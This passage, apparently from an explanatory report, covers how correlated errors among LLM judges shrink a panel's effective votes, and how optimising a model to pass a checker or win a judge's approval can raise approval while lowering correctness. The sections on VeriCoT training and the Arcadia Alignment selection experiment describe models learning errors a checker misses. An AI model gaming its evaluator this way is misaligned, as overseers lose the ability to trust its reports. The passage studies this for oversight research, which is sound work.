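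where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99 per cent for independent judges. The test included many sentences on which people disagree, so a panel may do better on clearer material. Still, at that correlation, no number of extra judges would be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes.

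A user can use this formula to discount a panel's agreement, but needs questions with known answers to measure the correlation between the judges' errors. Choosing models from different families may help somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and the average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

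### Training a model to pass the check

The figures for a checker's reliability come from arguments that models wrote without trying to pass it. If a developer rewards a model for passing, the model may learn to reason better or to make errors that the checker tends to miss.

Feng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to prefer traces that passed VeriCoT's checks over traces that failed. This raised the share of logically consistent traces by about 18 per cent in relative terms, while accuracy on biomedical and legal questions stayed level or improved. The result is promising because the training signal does not require known answers. But VeriCoT was also used to measure consistency, so the increase does not show that an independent checker would have found the reasoning better. Training could also reward premises that the language model judging them wrongly accepts.

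In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested how selecting more strongly for a judge's approval affects whether solutions are correct. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, then favoured the ones that a weaker model, acting as the judge, rated most highly. This imitates one effect of training without changing the model. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. But on a set of abstract puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

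Adding a critic, which pointed out possible flaws before the judge decided, removed the harmful effect on the programming problems. Letting the model answer the critic raised accuracy further on those problems but lowered it on problems that required Lean proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. The main experiment covered only 28 problems, and selecting among finished answers cannot reveal habits that a model would learn over months of training.

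Arcadia Alignment could tell that approval and accuracy diverged because every problem had a known answer or a test for correctness. A developer who trained a model on questions without either, such as whether the clinic's booking system works, would see only that more of the model's arguments were passing.
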